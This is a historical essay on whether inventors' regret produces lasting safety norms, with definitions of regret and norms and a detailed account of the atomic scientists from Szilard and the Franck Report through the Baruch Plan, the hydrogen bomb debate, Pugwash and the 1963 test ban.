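# How inventors' regret has shaped safety norms, from the atomic bomb to AI

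## What counts as regret, and what counts as a lasting safeguard?

Some scientists and engineers have publicly reassessed what they made. After 1945, several physicists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned to restrain it. In 1974, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments. Some social media designers have apologised for features that keep people scrolling, and some of the researchers whose work led to modern artificial intelligence (AI) now warn the public about it. Many people see these episodes as one story, in which makers come to regret what they made and their regret leads to rules that protect everyone else.

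The story probably fits some of these cases, but finding out which ones requires clear definitions of "regret" and "rules". "Regret" can mean several states of mind that lead people to act in different ways, and "rules" can range from an informal agreement to a treaty with inspectors.

### Four states of mind that look alike

In the plainest sense, to regret something is to wish that one had acted differently or that one's work had turned out differently. The British philosopher Bernard Williams put the central thought as "how much better if it had been otherwise". Scarre, in *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, adds that the thought must be at least slightly painful and that the person must be able to picture a realistic alternative, so wishing for a miracle doesn't count.

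People who feel guilty regret also judge that they acted wrongly given what they knew at the time. A driver who speeds and knocks down a pedestrian has grounds for it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said in December 2025 that he did not feel "guilty regret" (Sun, 2025). People who do feel it believe they broke a standard they already held. Their confession is therefore little evidence that anyone needs a new standard, since the problem may only be that nobody enforced the old one.

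Agent-regret is the regret a person feels for having caused a harm, even without fault. Williams coined the term in his essay "Moral Luck", where he gives the standard example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs out in front of him. A bystander may be just as horrified, but the driver also knows that he did it. Other people will rightly try to console him, yet Williams held that their sympathy presupposes "something special about his relation to the happening" (quoted in Voyiakis). Among scientists, the American botanist Arthur Galston is in a position close to the lorry driver's. The US military built on his plant research to develop the defoliant Agent Orange, and he campaigned against its use in Vietnam.

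Philosophers disagree about the limits of agent-regret. Gabriele Taylor thought the lorry driver should feel guilty. Most others, including Scarre, reply that guilt requires wrongdoing and the driver did nothing wrong, though he can still think "if only I had taken another road". Daniel Jacobson ties agent-regret to a person's own errors, which would exclude the lorry driver. Scarre also requires that the person played a decisive part in causing the harm, a condition that is hard to apply to science. Hundreds of people contribute to most large inventions, and a rival team would often have made the same invention a little later, so an inventor can feel strong agent-regret despite having made little difference.

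Anticipatory concern is worry about a harm that one's work might do but has not yet done. The classic example is from 1974, when biologists working on recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) asked for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on potentially dangerous experiments. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, stresses that no harm had occurred by then and that nobody had even performed those experiments. Popular accounts still describe the episode as regret, although the biologists had done nothing they wished to undo.

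The last state is regret at having raised the alarm. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 warning and later wished he hadn't. This regret pushes towards fewer rules, so not every regretful scientist favours caution.

None of these states includes a decision to do anything. Scarre separates regret from repentance, which typically involves resolving never to do such a thing again. But even repentance binds only the person who repents, while a rule about dangerous work also has to bind people who regret nothing, including rival laboratories that want to do the work first.

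### Norms, safeguards and credit

Political scientists define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). A safety norm, then, is a shared expectation about how people should do risky work, or whether they should do it at all. It need not be written down. A safeguard is a safety norm in concrete form, such as a review board, a funding condition, a company policy, a law or a treaty.

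A norm can be real while a powerful actor goes on ignoring it. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States explaining, in the 1990s, why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. Without a norm against mines, they argue, the government would have had nothing to explain. That is good evidence of a norm, but the mines were still in the ground. So it helps to hold safeguards to a harder standard. A lasting safeguard is one that

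- somebody can enforce;
- survives a change of leaders in the government, company or laboratory that adopted it;
- has stopped something that a powerful party wanted to do.

Enforcement is easiest where an authority has a point of control, meaning it can withhold something scarce that the work depends on, such as public grants, uranium or advanced computer chips. Survival under new leaders matters because many safeguards begin as one person's promise, which a successor never made. The strictest test is whether a safeguard has actually stopped someone. Applying it to rules that nobody has yet tried to break will seem unfair, but there is no way to tell whether a rule is strong until someone powerful challenges it. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives a mixed result. More than 120 states had signed by December 1997, including France and Britain, which both produced mines and so gave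 something up. The United States did not sign, so the treaty did not bind it.

How much credit the inventors deserve is a separate question. When a treaty follows a physicist's warning by some years, the warning may look like the cause even if it wasn't. Three tests help to check: whether the inventors proposed the safeguard or something recognisably like it, whether they swayed the people who decided, and whether it would probably have come without them. The last is the hard one, since nobody can rerun history, but one can look at who else was already pressing for the rule and whether some accident or scandal had forced a decision.

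Henry Dunant, the Geneva businessman who helped found the Red Cross, does well on all three. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he pressed for an international treaty, which became the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink trace the rule that armies must treat medics and the wounded as neutrals to his efforts. Dunant had not invented a weapon, but seeing what weapons did was apparently enough to make him act.

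### How a worry becomes a rule

Dunant is one of the models for Finnemore and Sikkink's general account of how norms spread. The process starts with campaigners they call norm entrepreneurs, who name a problem, dramatise it and try to persuade governments. These campaigners need an organisation to work from, and they nearly always have to compete with an older norm. Dunant had to persuade commanders who regarded captured medics as spoils of war, and part of the argument was that sparing them was compatible with winning.

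Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a new norm at roughly a third of all states, though some states matter more than others. A ban on mines, for example, needs the support of countries that make them. After the tipping point, in what they call a cascade, governments join because others have joined, because they want to look legitimate and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm. Women's suffrage followed this path. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

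Finnemore and Sikkink say that many norms never reach the tipping point, so even a stirring campaign by an inventor is weak evidence that a rule will follow. They list empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea among the motives of norm entrepreneurs, but not regret. Regret could contribute to any of these motives, though many campaigners act without it.

Experts can also shape policy more quietly, by advising governments. Haas (1992) described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals whose expertise governments recognise and whose knowledge bears on policy. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. When ministers don't know what a thinning ozone layer will do, or how to avert a nuclear war, they can't work out their own interests either, so they turn to people who seem to know. How the experts describe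 the problem then narrows the choice of remedies. If the experts then take posts in ministries and agencies, their view can outlast the crisis that brought them in. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with other ecologists.

Dunant had to seek out people to persuade, whereas Haas's experts wait for policymakers to ask for advice. Inventors have done both. The expert route seems to depend on some agreement, because a profession that quarrels in public gives a minister no clear advice. How much agreement it needs is debatable. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts behind nuclear arms control belonged to several factions. These factions shared some common ground against their rivals, and they still played a key part in spreading the idea.

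Haas cautioned that how far governments follow experts depends heavily on who holds power. One study in the same issue, of economic planning after the Second World War, found that expert agreement counted only in areas removed from political struggle. To estimate what would have happened anyway, the contributors compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. That is about as good a method as the subject allows, but later work has not used it as much as one would like. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most of the research has looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time.

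### The trouble with timing

Both accounts assume that somebody knows about the danger in time to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that this happens often. He set out his dilemma of control in 1980, and Genus and Stirling reprint his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, society could change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, the technology has spread, people and firms depend on it, and control "has become costly and slow".

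Because of this dilemma, inventors who feel regret after the harm have evidence but little power to change anything. Anticipatory concern comes early, when a small group might still change course, but the worried scientist has no proof, and colleagues can reasonably ask for some. Collingridge advised worrying less about prediction and keeping technologies correctable, for instance by keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

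Collingridge may have been too pessimistic. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares his dilemma with some forty years of later experience and finds it real but far from absolute. He considered nuclear power the clearest example of the dilemma, but the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl caused roughly thirty-five early deaths and a projected total of about 4,000 from cancer, which the article compares with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. Nuclear risks turned out to be manageable partly because they are concentrated in a small number of plants that have several layers of protection and are run by competent organisations.

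According to the same article, society has coped better with risks when the mechanism of harm was already familiar, such as soot from a new kind of engine, when designers could build precautions into the equipment, and when the danger came from research itself rather than from products already in use. It has coped worse with unfamiliar mechanisms, harms that depend on how people behave, and broad, loosely defined technologies. By these criteria, gene splicing in a laboratory should have been easier to control than social media, regardless of how their makers felt about them.

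### Why lists of regretful inventors mislead

Magazines and newspapers often publish lists of inventors who regret their inventions. Shaked's *From nuclear fallout to emoji callouts* is a typical example. It opens with Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and goes on to infinite scroll, pepper spray, the office cubicle, the emoticon and the labradoodle. It includes Tim Berners-Lee because the two slashes in web addresses turned out to be unnecessary. Shaked describes Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, as losing sleep over ChatGPT and, a few lines later, as having no regrets about it, which mixes anticipatory concern with regret in a single entry.

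Selection bias is a bigger problem than loose wording. Testing whether regret produces safeguards requires comparing how often safeguards followed when inventors felt regret and when they did not. A list of regretful inventors has no comparison group, like a drug trial in which everybody took the drug. It also misses people who acted early and quietly, because a scientist who withholds a dangerous result leaves nothing for a journalist to find.

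Some lasting safeguards did not depend on an inventor's regret. Thomas Midgley developed leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, and Shaked mentions him as someone who could not have foreseen the damage. He died in 1944, thirty years before chemists worked out that gases like Freon could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and Haas counts ozone among the cases in which an expert community shaped the outcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits civil aviation's long decline in fatal accidents to duplicated safety systems, standard designs and the habit of sharing lessons from each failure.

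## What did the atomic scientists regret, and what did they achieve by 1954?

Physicists worried about atomic bombs more than six years before the first one exploded. In January 1939, news reached the United States that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, a process soon known as fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, realized that if each splitting atom released extra neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction could be used as an explosive. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

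### Before Hiroshima

Szilard first tried to keep the research secret. In 1939 he urged physicists in New York and Paris not to publish their neutron measurements. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published that spring. American physicists set up a voluntary scheme for withholding fission papers in 1940, but by then the central facts were in print.

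Katja Grace, who studied the episode, thinks Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Grace thinks it probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more alert to the uses of their work. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American fission papers had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

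Meanwhile, Szilard was trying to get the weapon built. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might make an atomic bomb, and the American research grew in stages into the Manhattan Project. The same concern about what could happen led Szilard both to try to suppress the science and to help start the weapons programme.

Many of the scientists joined the project mainly because they feared Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came with the British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. *Rotblat Account* dates his first shock to March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had given up their own project, and Rotblat asked to leave.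 The intelligence chief produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily showed that the agents had made up the conversations in it, but he had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

Holdren, in *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His departure had no visible effect on the work, and could hardly have had one, since his colleagues didn't know why he left. Scientists who had doubts but stayed gave Rotblat several reasons. Most often, they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the scientists had no scruples about the work. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director,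 told Cahn in *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960) that Norris Bradbury had begged on principle to stay away, but was in uniform and had no choice. Bradbury succeeded Oppenheimer as director in 1945 and still held the post at the time of the interview.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged both Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to start negotiating over its control before an arms race began. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes", according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt saw him mainly as a possible security risk.

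The fullest warning came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose scientists had built the first reactor and by 1945 had time to think about what came next. James Franck chaired a committee of seven there that included Szilard. As a German officer in the First World War, Franck had served in the unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield. The political scientist John Mark Hansen writes in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that Franck came to regret this deeply. Unusually, his regret over one weapon came before an effort to restrain another. Whether it caused the effort is less clear, since the other six members had no such past.

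*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 11 June 1945) argued largely from American self-interest. Secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. The United States couldn't rely on a uranium monopoly either, since the Soviet Union was too large to have none. A bigger stockpile wouldn't help, because atomic bombs favour whoever strikes first and American industry was concentrated in a few crowded cities. That left international control, which would require trust that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. The report proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

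They also thought the United States should hold back even if control proved impossible, because the race would start in earnest the morning after the first explosion and the country needed as long a lead as it could get. They guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Groves, who had far more secret information than the scientists, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948.

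Franck took the report to Washington the next day, where an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town. A military censor later inked over parts of the report and changed its claim that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a "thousand" times. A panel of four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, turned down the demonstration. They concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. Oppenheimer recalled in the interview with Cahn that officials had taken the use of the bomb for granted and asked the panel for a written opinion only when the Chicago protests came in.

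Szilard had already appealed to James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, who refused to pass his memorandum to President Truman. In early July he began a petition. In the first version, which appears in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman to rule out any use of atomic bombs in that phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures at Chicago. He softened it to win more, and on 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, 70 people including Szilard signed the final text.

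In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) conceded that atomic bombs "may very well be an effective method of warfare". He and the other signers asked Truman not to use them unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had knowingly refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard also warned that a nation that set the precedent of using the bombs might have to answer for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The petition went through army channels, Groves held it until August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. Officials drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when each had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that they used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

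Edward Teller, later the chief promoter of the hydrogen bomb, could have circulated the petition at Los Alamos but decided against it after talking to Oppenheimer. Long afterwards he said he regretted letting himself be persuaded so easily, though he did not become an advocate of restraint in anything else.

### What Oppenheimer and Einstein said afterwards

Oppenheimer, usually the first inventor named for his regret, told Truman in October 1945 that he had blood on his hands. Truman, who considered the decision to use the bomb his own, later called him a "cry-baby scientist" who had sat wringing his hands. But about a week after the meeting, in a speech to the scientists at Los Alamos, *The fix we are in*, Oppenheimer (1945) declined to apologise. He said they had made the bomb because it was "an organic necessity", and added, "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing." He also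 called atomic weapons a very grave crisis and rejected the comforting view that they were just another weapon.

Oppenheimer's best-known remark about the scientists' responsibility is from a 1947 lecture, in which he said that "the physicists have known sin". Time's *Expiation*, a report on the published text, took this as an admission of guilt. But he had qualified the remark heavily, as true "in some sort of crude sense", and most of the passages Time quoted praise science as a way of life from which other people might learn.

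By 1960 Oppenheimer had learned that Japan had been trying to negotiate through Moscow and that its cabinet had been divided. He told Cahn that if he had known this at the time, he would have wanted a much more explicit warning and tried for a negotiated peace without the bomb. For a demonstration, he would have chosen an evacuated industrial area over the empty desert. Five years later, in CBS News' *Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview*, he was still not "confident that a better course was then open". He believed that the scientists had "a great cause", though he did not think their consciences should be entirely easy. BBVA OpenMind's *Oppenheimer from the Atomic Bomb to Pacifism* reports him saying in his last years that he would do it all again.

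Together, these statements fit agent-regret quite well. Oppenheimer felt that the deaths were partly his doing, and with hindsight he wished that the government had used the bomb differently or not at all. He never expressed guilty regret in these statements about building it.

Einstein expressed stronger regret, though he had played a smaller part. He never worked on the Manhattan Project, because the government considered him a security risk, and he called his part "quite indirect". According to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*, he usually answered critics by saying that his only act had been to write to Roosevelt. He told *Newsweek* that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing."

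In 1954 Einstein told an old friend that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" of his life. The Jerusalem Post's *How Dr. Einstein learned to stop worrying and love the bomb* quotes only that part of the sentence. The study guide Shmoop's *Albert Einstein* includes the rest, in which he said there had been some justification, the danger that the Germans would make bombs. He regretted how things turned out but still thought he'd had a reason to sign. He may also have overrated the letter. In a lecture published by the Atomic Photographers Guild (2018), the speaker complained that it has overshadowed the MAUD Report, a 1941 British study of whether a bomb was feasible.

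Many of their colleagues regretted nothing. In the magazine profile featured in Longreads' *A Profile of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), Percy Bridgman, the Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, said there was "no sin connected with it". He reasoned that scientists find facts and are not responsible for what nature contains. This is a decent defence of whoever discovered fission, but a weaker one of the people who designed a weapon and advised on its use. Others argued, more convincingly, that the bomb would prevent wars. Oppenheimer recalled that for a month or two after the first test, people at Los Alamos drank to the hope "that there would be no more wars". Someone who believed this could work on the bomb with a clear conscience and still campaign to control it.

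### Civilian control at home

In October 1945 the War Department's allies in Congress introduced the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a large say in American atomic energy and threatened stiff prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior scientists in government, supported it, but most of the younger scientists did not. They had spent the war under Groves's rule that each laboratory should know only its own part of the work. They formed associations at their sites, which then joined together as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists.

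Between October and December, about thirty of the scientists went to Washington, where they briefed senators, wrote articles and spoke on the radio. They had never lobbied before, but they understood the bomb and hardly anyone in Congress did. Support for the bill faded, even from Truman, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with an all-civilian commission. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 nearly reversed this shift by reviving support for military control. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have leaked the news. McMahon's side eventually accepted a committee of military officers to liaise with the commission, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

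This law comes closest to a lasting safeguard of anything the atomic scientists attempted in these years. A federal agency enforced it, civilian control outlived Truman's presidency, and the army lost the control it had wanted and nearly got. The scientists deserve a good share of the credit, since without their campaign the first bill would quite possibly have passed in the autumn of 1945. But they were defending their own working lives as well as the public. According to Hansen's account in The Atlantic, the Chicago group wanted to free science from official secrecy. They largely failed, because Congress wrote very strict secrecy into the Act.

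The number of bombs grew under civilian control. The new Atomic Energy Commission's main business was making them, and the world's stock rose from under twenty in 1947 to over a hundred in 1949.

### The plan for a world authority

The scientists' larger aim was international control of atomic energy. Bush and Conant, neither of whom was repentant, had suggested international inspections as early as September 1944. In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out a policy. The committee's consultants knew almost nothing about atomic energy, except for Oppenheimer, who taught the others and then drafted most of the report.

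Acheson's committee wrote, in the covering letter to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, that a mere promise to outlaw atomic war offered little hope of security. Oppenheimer's group thought that inspections alone would not be enough either. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Bomb-making could be controlled through the supply of uranium, as the Franck committee had recognized when it suggested rationing the ore. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single nation would hold them all if the system collapsed. National governments could still run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope, which was supposed to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing does not work, so the experts were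 wrong on one of the few technical points that nobody else on the committee could have checked.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the United States keep its bombs during the early stages and hand them over in phases. The consultants admitted that this would end the American monopoly sooner, but they thought it would end in any case.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote it. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to shield them. His version left mining and refining to private industry and began with a survey of Soviet uranium, so that the Americans would learn one of Moscow's main secrets before giving up anything of their own. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the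 dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, while keeping the veto. In the December vote, ten countries supported Baruch, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. Negotiations continued until 1949, according to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*.

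Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any of several causes would probably have been enough to make the plan fail, so Baruch was not solely to blame. Any staged plan favours one side at each stage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin regarded as vital to his country's survival. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Policy was also muddled. Baruch spent months fighting over the veto, although other countries could go to war against a treaty-breaker whether or not there was a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even clear and well-informed policymaking would not have saved the plan.

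The scientists also fared badly in the process. Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared, and they had no effective response. The historian Barton Bernstein observed that they had put far more effort into the domestic bill than into studying the plan for international control. The quarrel over the May–Johnson bill had also divided them. The diplomat George Kennan met some of them in August 1946 and found them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that Einstein's preferred solution was a world government to which the great powers would commit all their military strength, a proposal that did not change such opinions.

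### Did the scientists frighten the public into an arms race?

Paul Boyer, a historian of American culture, argued that the campaign did real damage, first in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) and again the next year in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the journal that the Chicago group had founded. The scientists had set out to scare people, hoping that frightened citizens would demand international control. Harold Urey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, published an article titled "I'm a Frightened Man" in January 1946, and speakers all over the country described what one bomb would do to the local city. When control failed, Boyer argued, the fear remained, and people who had been told that atomic attack was imminent and that there was no defence were ready to believe that having more bombs than the Russians would keep them safe.

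The Franck Report gives this some support. It describes Pearl Harbor repeated "in thousandfold magnification" in every major city, and its fallback argument, if control was impossible, was about keeping the American lead for as long as possible. A reader who gave up on the treaty could use the same premises to justify an arms build-up.

But the argument is weak as an explanation of the arms race. In September 1945, before the campaign had properly begun, about 70 per cent of Americans polled already opposed sharing the secret of the bomb. News of Soviet spies, the Soviet test and the Korean War would have alarmed the public even without the scientists' campaign. In a 1947 poll, most people thought that atomic bombs made war less likely, which suggests that they were not terrified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that teaching Americans about "the horrors of future wars of mass destruction"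 would endanger the country's security, so they evidently expected fear to make people less willing to fight. And Stalin was building a bomb regardless of American opinion. Boyer probably shows that the scientists misjudged what fear would do and gave hawks some useful material, but it is much harder to show that a calmer campaign would have led to fewer bombs.

### The hydrogen bomb

When Oppenheimer returned to his desk after the first atomic test in July 1945, he found a report with new measurements of the reaction between tritium and deuterium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The measurements were relevant to a far more powerful weapon, which would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen. He told Cahn that the results were "very favorable—or ominous".

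The question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb became urgent after the Soviet test of August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists set up under the 1946 Act and chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. All eight members present advised against a crash programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the country should never build the weapon, which might become an instrument of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested that the United States first invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to develop one. The committee still accepted fission bombs, and the same report recommended making more of them for battlefield use. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report in 1945, was abroad, but he had written that he could not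 bring himself to conclude that the country should hold back.

The commissioners split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. Teller, the Joint Chiefs and several powerful members of Congress wanted it. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and ordered the work to continue. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Oppenheimer's resistance faded. He later testified that the new design was "technically sweet", and that people go ahead with such things and argue afterwards about what to do with them. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon three years later.

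This was anticipatory concern again, this time from people with a formal right to advise the government. They had the expertise and near-unanimity that Haas associated with influential expert communities, but the president, who believed a rival was about to build the weapon, decided against them.

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives of the 1930s and 1940s, but the commission's general manager also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and slowing work on it. In *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*, Oppenheimer replied that he had never belonged to the Communist Party. At the hearing in the spring of 1954, Rabi reminded the board that Oppenheimer had given the country the atomic bomb and asked, "what more do you want, mermaids?" Teller testified that he would prefer to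 see the country's vital interests in other hands.

The security board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one, citing "fundamental defects" of character. It is hard to say how much his advice against the hydrogen bomb counted, because he had also admitted lying to security officers in 1943, which gave the commission a separate reason. Whatever its motives, other scientists could easily see that giving unwelcome advice was risky. The Department of Energy vacated the decision in December 2022, fifty-five years after his death.

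## Did scientists bring about the nuclear treaties, and do these still hold?

On 1 March 1954, six weeks before Oppenheimer's security hearing began, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Most of the argument about the bomb had until then concerned a future war, but now testing had visibly harmed people in peacetime, and scientists could measure the fallout.

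### The manifesto and the Pugwash meetings

Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, worked out from Japanese analyses of the ash that much of the bomb's energy came from fission in a uranium casing, which made it far dirtier than the public had been told. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who then drafted an appeal for eminent scientists to sign. Einstein signed it in April 1955, a week before he died. Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to reporters in London on 9 July, and eleven people eventually signed it, according to Pugwash's *London launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*.

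The manifesto asked governments to give up war itself. Russell thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would help reduce tension, but that both sides would start making them again as soon as fighting broke out. Few of the signatories were repentant bomb-makers. Rotblat was the only one who had worked at Los Alamos. The signatories also included Percy Bridgman, who had seen no sin in making the bomb, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep his neutron measurements secret in 1939.

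Russell also wanted scientists from both blocs to meet. That took two more years because of organisational and political difficulties, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries, three of them from the Soviet Union, met at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's retreat in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The meetings that followed took the village's name. Russell and Einstein had both favoured a strong world government, but Pugwash grew into a much looser network of national groups, which, as Sundaram notes, worked and raised money in different ways.

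Participants came as individuals, met in private and agreed not to attribute remarks, so they could try out an idea without committing a government to it. The Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend and reported back afterward. This limited what they could say, but it also meant that an argument made to a Soviet physicist over dinner might reach the Kremlin. Some of the Americans were just as close to their own government. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow meeting in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

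### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

The campaign against testing depended largely on concern about strontium-90, a fission product that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, children drink the milk, and their bones and teeth absorb the strontium.

Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had turned down a job at Los Alamos, wrote a petition against nuclear testing in May 1957 with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. In January 1958 he gave it to the United Nations, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries. A Senate subcommittee later demanded to know who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused to say. Edward Teller, who wanted testing to continue, argued that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Neither side could settle how dangerous fallout was, because any deaths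 it caused would be scattered among millions of cancers from other causes.

To get better evidence of exposure, Commoner and other scientists and citizens in St. Louis began asking parents in December 1958 to send in their children's milk teeth. By 1970 they had collected roughly 320,000. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising steadily in children born in the early 1950s. The most quoted finding is that children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much in their teeth as those born in 1950. That figure can't have influenced the treaty of 1963, because those children did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. At the time, people knew only about the earlier, smaller rise. The survey measured exposure rather than illness, although exposure alone probably worried many parents.

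Khrushchev had already paused Soviet tests in 1958, and Eisenhower joined him five months later. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* credits this pause with helping to lead to the eventual treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A permanent ban on all tests failed over verification, since an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, scientists from both sides suggested sealed, unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", and Khrushchev offered that December to accept three of them. He would also allow two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted eight to ten, and later seven. He believed that American contacts, including Wiesner, had told Soviet officials that a few would be enough. If so, the informal channel that produced the black-box proposal had also helped to spread a misunderstanding.

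In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. *30 years later* (2026), by the international doctors' movement IPPNW, attributes the treaty to protests over health and the environment, and adds that the nuclear powers went on testing underground to develop new weapons. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. It largely ended the fallout from their tests without slowing the arms race, as might be expected when the campaign had focused on contaminated milk.

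### Sakharov's arithmetic

Andrei Sakharov fits the popular story of the regretful inventor better than anyone in the West. He was a chief designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and he turned against testing while still building weapons. In 1957 he estimated that fallout would eventually kill about 10,000 people per megaton, many of them through radioactive carbon that would persist for thousands of years. Tests up to then totaled roughly 50 megatons, which implied half a million deaths. His estimate assumed that every dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk. That is still debatable at very low doses, but it was a reasonable assumption, and Sakharov took the result personally.

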